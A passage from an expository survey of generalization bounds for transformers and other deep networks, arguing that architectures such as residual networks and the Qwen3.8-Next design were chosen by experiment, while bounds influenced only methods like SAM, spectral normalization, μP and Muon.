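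In May 2026, Sakai and Imaizumi's *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* applied to transformers the method that Ledent, Alves and Lei had used for rank-sparse networks. The method counts a matrix's large singular values and uses a norm for the rest. The table gives the main factor in each bound when every matrix has a spectral norm of order 1. The bound on the generalization gap is this factor divided by √n, up to constants and logarithms.

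| Further limit on each matrix | Edelman and colleagues | Trauger and Tewari | Sakai and Imaizumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C^L · L^1.5 · h | C^L · L^1.5 · h^1.5 | √L · h |
| Rank at most r | C^L · L^1.5 · √(rh) | C^L · L^1.5 · √r · h | √(rLh) |
| Frobenius norm at most F | F · C^L · L^1.5 · √h | F · C^L · L^1.5 · h | √F · C^(L/2) · L · h^0.75 |

For 12 layers of width 768, matrices of rank 64 and a million training sequences, Edelman and colleagues' value in the rank row is 9.2 if C is 1 and about 38,000 if C is 2. Sakai and Imaizumi's factor is 0.77 in both cases, but with sequences of 512 tokens, the omitted factor √ln(nT) alone raises it to about 3.4.

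The first row shows that the new bound does best when it uses the norms least. There, √L · h is the square root of Lh², which is the number of weights in the network up to a constant factor. The bound avoids the factor C^L by counting weights, so the magnification of errors matters only inside a logarithm.

The same happened on trained networks. Sakai and Imaizumi took published checkpoints of BERT Miniatures, small versions of a transformer that learns by predicting masked words. They adapted the main factors to BERT's architecture, computed them, and scaled each curve to equal 1 for the smallest model. Their factor grew more slowly with depth and width than Edelman and colleagues' factor. For every matrix in every model, the best choice was to count the rank and ignore the norms of the smaller singular values. This is partly because BERT's design limits the matrices of each attention head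 to a rank of at most 64.

Each curve starts at 1, so the comparison shows how fast the bounds grow, not how large they are. One bound could be a thousand times the other for the smallest model and still have the flatter curve. Sakai and Imaizumi say that the complete bounds are probably vacuous at this scale, and the checkpoints lack the training losses needed to measure the actual generalization gaps. Their theorem also covers a simplified transformer with one head per layer and no residual connections. Both factors grow with depth and width, so neither gives a designer a reason to build a larger model.

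*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much the error of the transformer with the lowest training loss exceeds that of the best one in its class, and reports a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n. Its general inequality adds the logarithm of the covering number at precision δ, divided by n, to a term proportional to δ. If the cover counts D free parameters, the logarithm is about D ln(1/δ), and taking δ = 1/n gives a bound of roughly D ln(n)/n. For a norm-based cover, the logarithm grows like 1/δ², so the best δ is proportional to 1/n^(1/3) and the bound shrinks at that rate, which is slower than 1/√n. The faster rate doesn't help an overparameterized model either. When D is four times n, D/n is 4, while √(D/n) is 2.

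### Inputs longer than those in training

These theorems assume that training and test sequences come from the same distribution, including their lengths. So even a bound that does not grow with T does not imply that a transformer trained on short texts will work on long ones.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, treat the two questions together for transformers that compute with limited precision and have no position markers. They prove that if two such transformers agree on all strings up to a length C, they agree on all longer strings. For a learner that fits its data exactly, the bound on the error at longer lengths is inversely proportional to the number of examples times the probability that a suitable random count reaches C. With a two-letter alphabet and C = 10, that probability is 1/1,024 for training strings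 of length 10 and 0.59 for length 20, so doubling the length reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. If the training strings are shorter than C, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of examples. The number of examples needed depends on the network's size and arithmetic precision, not on norms.

### Why a lower bound does not make a better architecture

Suppose a theorem bounds the generalization gap by 5 for one architecture and by 50 for another. The actual gaps could be 0.3 and 0.1. The bounds reliably rank the two architectures only if both are too large by about the same factor, and nothing in the theory ensures this.

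The convolutional bounds show how much looser one bound can be than another. For a five-layer network with 1,024 positions per layer, replacing the norms of the full matrices with those of the filters lowers the product of the norms by a factor of 3 × 10⁷. The network and its test error don't change. If the bounds for two architectures differ by a factor of ten million, the whole difference could therefore come from how thoroughly theorists have analyzed each one.

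Even a perfectly tight bound on the generalization gap would not measure how well an architecture fits its training data. A network that gives every image the same label has no complexity and almost no gap, but it is wrong on 90% of CIFAR10. In Galanti and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 training images, the six-layer network had a ratio ρ/√n more than four times that of the five-layer network, and their generalization gaps were nearly equal. But the six-layer network had the lower test error, 3.2% against 4.8%, because it made half as many errors on the training set. Choosing the network with the smaller ratio would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one. The two networks used different settings for the norms and weight decay, so depth may not be the cause of the difference in error.

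The bounds also don't account for which weights training reaches. Their norms come from a trained network, so a designer doesn't know them when choosing an architecture, and the architecture affects which weights gradient descent finds. Edelman and colleagues give an example in which training matters more than norms. They prove that a transformer can compute the parity of s hidden bits in a string of T bits with weights about as large as it needs for other functions that depend only on how many of those s bits are 1, such as whether all of them are. A norm-based bound therefore implies that these functions need a similar number of training examples. But learning a parity by full-batch gradient descent takes on the order of T^s steps, which is 64 million for three bits among 400. They did find that transformers can learn three-bit parities, though the strings had only 10 to 20 bits.

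To prove that one architecture needs less data than another, we need an upper bound on the number of examples the first needs and a lower bound on the number the second needs. Simon Du and coauthors proved both bounds in 2018 for a simple convolutional network with one linear filter. As Lin and Zhang report, a filter with m weights needs on the order of m/ε² examples to reach an error of ε, while a fully connected network needs on the order of d/ε², where d is the number of input coordinates. For a filter with nine weights and an image with 1,024 pixels, the fully connected network needs about a hundred times as many examples. This result holds when a convolutional network of this kind generated the labels, an assumption that makes convolution the right choice.

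## How are architectures chosen, and what part have bounds played?

Designers choose architectures mainly by training several versions and comparing their loss, accuracy, cost and stability. Generalization bounds have inspired a few training methods and were later used to justify others, but people have chosen what to use based on experiments. Theory has more directly influenced the size of the initial weights and of each training step.

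### Residual networks solved a training problem

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks because deeper plain networks were hard to train. On CIFAR10, a plain network with 56 layers had higher training and test error than one with 20, so overfitting did not explain its worse test error.

In principle, the deeper network could match the shallower one's training error by copying its 20 trained layers and having the other 36 pass their input on unchanged. Training did not find a solution that good. Vanishing signals were an unlikely cause, since the networks used batch normalization. Tripling the number of training steps did not help.

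Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that a stack of layers has trouble learning to pass its input on unchanged, so they designed residual blocks to make this easier. A block with input x outputs x + g(x), which equals x when the weights of g are zero. The table gives error rates on ImageNet's validation images.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

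The plain and residual networks have the same number of weights at each depth, so a bound based on the number of weights has the same value for both. He and colleagues attribute the improvement at 34 layers to lower training error, which a bound on the generalization gap does not limit.

The need to save memory and time also shaped the design. Putting a learned matrix on every skip connection gave the 34-layer network its lowest error, 24.19%. He and colleagues instead chose to use such matrices only where the layer size changes, which gave an error of 24.52%.

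Overfitting did appear at an extreme depth. On CIFAR10, residual networks with 110 and 1,202 layers had similar training errors, but test error was 6.43% for the 110-layer network and 7.93% for the 1,202-layer one. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the difference to the larger network's size, 19.4 million weights compared with 1.7 million. A bound that grows with depth would be lower for the 110-layer network than for the 1,202-layer one, but it would be lower still for the 20-layer residual network, which had the highest test error of the three at 8.75%.

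### How a 2026 language model got its design

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team tested design changes for a language model. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that its layers contain many alternative sub-networks and use only a few for each token. It uses about 6 billion of its 125 billion weights at a time. For every proposed change, the team measured the loss, the benchmark scores, the resources needed to train and run the model, and the effect on training stability.

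One choice concerned attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. The team trained three versions of a 25-billion-weight model on 480 billion tokens. With full attention in every layer, the average score on nine benchmarks was 49.9%. Limiting three of every four layers to a window of 128 tokens raised it to 51.2%. Replacing those layers with Gated DeltaNet, which summarizes the earlier text in a memory of fixed size, raised it to 53.8%. The team chose this version, which also needs less computation on long texts.

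Another choice concerned the skip connections. Qiu and colleagues tried carrying information between layers in four parallel streams instead of one.

| Design | Training loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skip connections | 1.617 | 50.9% |
| Four streams, same mixing for every input | 1.596 | 52.5% |
| Four streams, mixing that depends on the input | 1.594 | 54.5% |
| Gated Residual (the team's choice) | 1.590 | 54.7% |

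Letting the mixing depend on the input lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the average score by two points. Making a lookup table for short sequences of tokens ten times larger lowered the loss from 1.553 to 1.526, but accuracy on a set of school math problems fell from 65.1% to 63.0%. Even a perfectly tight bound on the loss would not have predicted these changes in score.

Some problems appeared only later in training. Removing the position markers from the full-attention layers made little difference during pretraining, but after further training the model more often failed to stop writing. Letting each block read only two of the four streams also seemed harmless at first but later clearly hurt quality.

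*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* tests stability by training smaller models at four times the best learning rate. The previous design, trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), had 183 sudden jumps in loss per 10,000 steps. The new design, trained with Muon, had none. The paper's text and reference list contain no generalization bounds.

Other developers give similar reasons for their choices. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes a 12-billion-weight model whose developers tested each architectural choice under the constraint that the model run fast on ordinary graphics processors. The Korean model Solar Open 2 also replaces full attention in three of every four layers. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), this allows a context of a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation that full attention in every layer would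 need.

Many design choices have much weaker evidence behind them. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Other language models classified the reports' claims, and no human checked the results. The reports contained 73 claims of a new architectural or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison between models with and without the change, and 34 came with no comparison. Four reports mentioned more than one training run.

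Developers also take much of their design from existing models. Of the 48 language-model architectures added to a widely used software library in 2025, 39 reuse another model's code for at least two of their three main building blocks, though the library encourages this. In the library's code, the attention block of Alibaba's earlier Qwen3 differs from that of Meta's Llama by two added lines, two changed lines and an optional setting.

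Türkoğlu cites a 2021 experiment in which Sharan Narang and coauthors tried many published changes to the transformer in a shared codebase and found that most did not improve performance. A theory that predicted which changes help would therefore be valuable.

### When there is almost no gap to bound

Bounds give an upper limit on the generalization gap, but in language-model pretraining this gap is often tiny. If every batch contains new text, the training curve already measures generalization, because the loss on a batch just before the model trains on it is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text from the same source. Qiu and colleagues rank several skip-connection designs by final training loss, which makes sense only if that loss is a good substitute for the loss on new text.

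The gap returns when developers reuse the same text many times. Niklas Muennighoff and coauthors found in 2023 that repeating text up to four times gives nearly the same loss as training on an equal amount of new text, but further repetition helps less and less.

Even the informative bounds for language models are too coarse for these comparisons. The bound in Finzi and colleagues' example allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token, while the best and worst designs in the table above differ by only 0.027. To rank those two designs reliably, such a bound would have to overestimate both by nearly the same amount, with a difference smaller than about 1.5% of the 1.8-nat gap.

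In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020), Preetum Nakkiran, Behnam Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi tested whether learning speed matters more than the generalization gap for image classifiers, which are usually trained on each image many times. They compared training on a fixed set of images with training for the same number of steps on images that were always new. The test errors often stayed close until the network had nearly fitted the fixed set. Convolutional networks beat multilayer perceptrons on the fixed set, and they also learned faster from new images, where there is no training set to overfit.

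A designer choosing an architecture for a large model therefore needs to know how fast each candidate's loss falls as computation increases. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that within one family of architectures, the loss follows a power law in computation, data and model size. The exponent can decide which family is better. Suppose the loss above its lowest possible value is C^(−0.05) for architecture A and 1.1 · C^(−0.07) for architecture B, where C is computation as a multiple of that used in a small pilot run.

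| Computation C | Architecture A | Architecture B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.577 |

A does better in the pilot run, but B is better once C exceeds about 117. At C = 10,000, A would need about six times as much computation to match B.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and coauthors compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The two did about equally well on tokens near the start of a passage, but only transformers kept improving as the context grew longer. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay and coauthors trained ten kinds of models at several sizes and found that the best kind could change with size.

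Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers perform similarly on images when given the same compute, data and training methods. They also say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent from the data and the architecture.

### Four methods with some connection to bounds

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) has the clearest link to a bound. Pierre Foret and coauthors, including Neyshabur, introduced it in 2020. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and then applies that gradient to the original weights. Foret and coauthors motivated the method with a PAC-Bayes bound of the form

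test loss ≤ (highest training loss within distance ρ of w) + (a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ²),

which holds with high probability if adding random noise to the weights does not lower the average test loss. SAM approximately minimizes the main term, and ordinary weight decay replaces the other. SAM improved the accuracy of many image classifiers, though each step costs about twice as much as usual.

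The bound led to a useful method, but later tests cast doubt on whether it explains why SAM works. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found in 2022 that SAM works well when it looks for a separate worst direction for each small group of examples. Using one direction for the whole training set, as the bound does, gave little or no benefit. In 2023 Maximilian Müller and coauthors moved only the weights of the normalization layers, typically about 0.1% of the total, and sometimes got better results than by moving all the weights.

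Path-SGD uses a norm that came from research on bounds. In the network v·ReLU(ux), where x, u and v are positive, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv. At u = v = 1, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes each weight by a fraction ηg of its size. A rescaled copy with u = 100 and v = 0.01 computes the same function, but the step changes u by a fraction 0.0001ηg and v by a fraction 10,000ηg. Path-SGD divides the gradient for u by v² and the gradient for v by u², which makes both fractions ηg in every such copy.

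Neyshabur and coauthors reported that their update gave better results than SGD on several small image datasets. Their main argument for it was that it treats rescaled networks alike, and no bound showed that the resulting networks would generalize better. The update did not become standard.

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. Takeru Miyato and coauthors introduced it in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They wanted to limit the discriminator's Lipschitz constant, which is its maximum slope, because theory suggested that unlimited slopes make adversarial training unstable.

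The idea of limiting spectral norms did not come from a generalization bound. Yuichi Yoshida and Miyato had already penalized large spectral norms in classifiers to make predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. Their preprint appeared a month before the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Farzan Farnia and coauthors later derived generalization bounds for networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs, and used them to justify spectral normalization in that setting. For generative adversarial networks, Zinan Lin and coauthors concluded in 2021 that the method helps by keeping gradients from becoming too large or too small.

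Training-free scores are meant to rank architectures before training. In *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (2020), Joe Mellor and coauthors feed a batch of images through an untrained network and record which ReLU units each image switches on. The score is higher if different images produce more distinct patterns. This idea did not come from a generalization bound. In 2022, Yao Shu and coauthors derived bounds that support several other, gradient-based scores, but those scores were already in use.

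The scores have a mixed record. Colin White and coauthors found in 2022 that counting the weights or the arithmetic operations was competitive with more elaborate scores. In these collections of architectures, those with more weights were usually more accurate, whereas a bound that counts weights gets worse as weights are added.

### Norms that set the size of a step

The rules for initial weights come from a calculation of typical signal size. Suppose each unit in a ReLU network has d inputs and independent random weights with mean zero and variance s². The mean square of its output before the ReLU is d · s² times the mean square of its inputs. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero, which halves the mean square. To keep the mean square constant from layer to layer, we need d · s²/2 = 1, or s² = 2/d. Kaiming He and coauthors published this rule in 2015 and used it in their residual networks.

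If we used 1/d instead, each layer would halve the mean square, and after 50 layers the signal would be about 34 million times smaller. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* describes this and similar techniques as attempts to keep each layer's activations and gradients close to a standard size.

A norm-based bound cannot guide the choice of weight scale because rescaling the weights of a network without bias terms leaves the normalized margin unchanged. But the scale can determine whether gradient descent makes any progress.

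A similar calculation shows how to adjust the learning rate when a network gets wider. One step of Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. In a unit with d inputs of typical size 1, the effects of these changes tend to add up rather than cancel, so the unit's output changes by about ηd. To keep the output change the same at every width, η should be proportional to 1/d. Going from 256 to 4,096 units per layer means dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by 16.

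The maximal update parameterization, or μP, extends this reasoning to all layers. Developers can then find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues present an experiment with transformers in which the best learning rate fell as width grew under the usual settings but stayed nearly constant under μP. They add that the theory describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the learning rate transfers so well at practical sizes.

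The theory behind Muon uses the spectral norm to limit each update. Adding a matrix D to a layer's weights changes its output for an input x by Dx, whose length is at most ‖D‖‖x‖, so limiting the spectral norm ‖D‖ limits the change for every input. The idealized Muon update sets the gradient's nonzero singular values to the limit. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss fastest among all updates within the limit.

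For example, suppose the gradient has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, and the step's spectral norm is limited to 0.01. An ordinary gradient descent step then lowers the loss by about 0.01 · (10 + 99 · 0.1) = 0.2, while a Muon step lowers it by about 0.01 · (10 + 99) = 1.1.

Spectral generalization bounds multiply the same worst-case limit over all the layers of a trained network. An optimizer applies this limit to one layer and one step at a time, and the designer sets it directly. A loose limit makes the step smaller than necessary, but tuning the learning rate can correct that.

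Greg Yang, James Simon and Jeremy Bernstein used this approach in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) to explain how updates should change with width. If the entries of a layer's d inputs and m outputs have typical size 1, the input vector has length about √d and the output vector about √m. An update that changes the outputs by a fixed fraction then needs a spectral norm proportional to √(m/d). For layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the required norm is the same at any width.

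Practice follows the theory only in part. Qiu and colleagues multiply the Muon update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, so its entries have a typical size of 0.2 whatever the matrix's shape. The update's spectral norm therefore grows with the matrix, from 6.4 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix to 12.8 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, before multiplication by the learning rate. They set the learning rate using trends fitted to earlier training runs. They also kept AdamW for the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts, because Muon made it unstable early in training.

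### Should a bound guide design?

Researchers disagree about whether generalization bounds should be expected to guide architecture design. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* takes the ambitious view that a meaningful bound "can inform the design of novel learning systems". Its example is the VC-dimension bound, which it acknowledges is vacuous for overparameterized models. Following this bound when designing deep networks would mean using fewer weights or much more data, which would have excluded many of the networks that work best.

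The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* objects that a generalization bound is a theorem, so no experiment can refute it once it has been correctly proved. The bound alone therefore does not predict which of two networks will do better, as a scientific theory should. Jiang and colleagues tested the additional hypothesis that networks with smaller bounds generalize better. The post accepts this as a fair but somewhat forced test, and notes that most bounds do badly on it.

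The objection also explains why the theory of learning rates has been easier to use. If μP predicted the wrong learning rate for wide networks, a few training runs would show it. But a bound that allows an error rate of 300% is still correct when the network's error is 5%, so comparing the two doesn't show how to improve the network or the theorem.

Simon and colleagues prefer theories that accurately predict average behavior to ones that give worst-case guarantees. They are optimistic about such theories but concede that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". *Quick Paper Review*, a response to their article, describes widespread pessimism about deep learning theory among academic researchers and the people who build AI models.

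PAC-Bayes and compression bounds support Wilson's advice to combine a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions. That advice can influence design, but it does not determine choices such as how many layers should use full attention.

Others want bounds mainly to certify a network's error rate. María Pérez-Ortiz and coauthors, in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021), train randomized networks to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound directly. They hope that people will eventually be able to train on all their data and still guarantee an error rate, without a test set. A bound can serve this purpose without ranking architectures or explaining why one learns faster.
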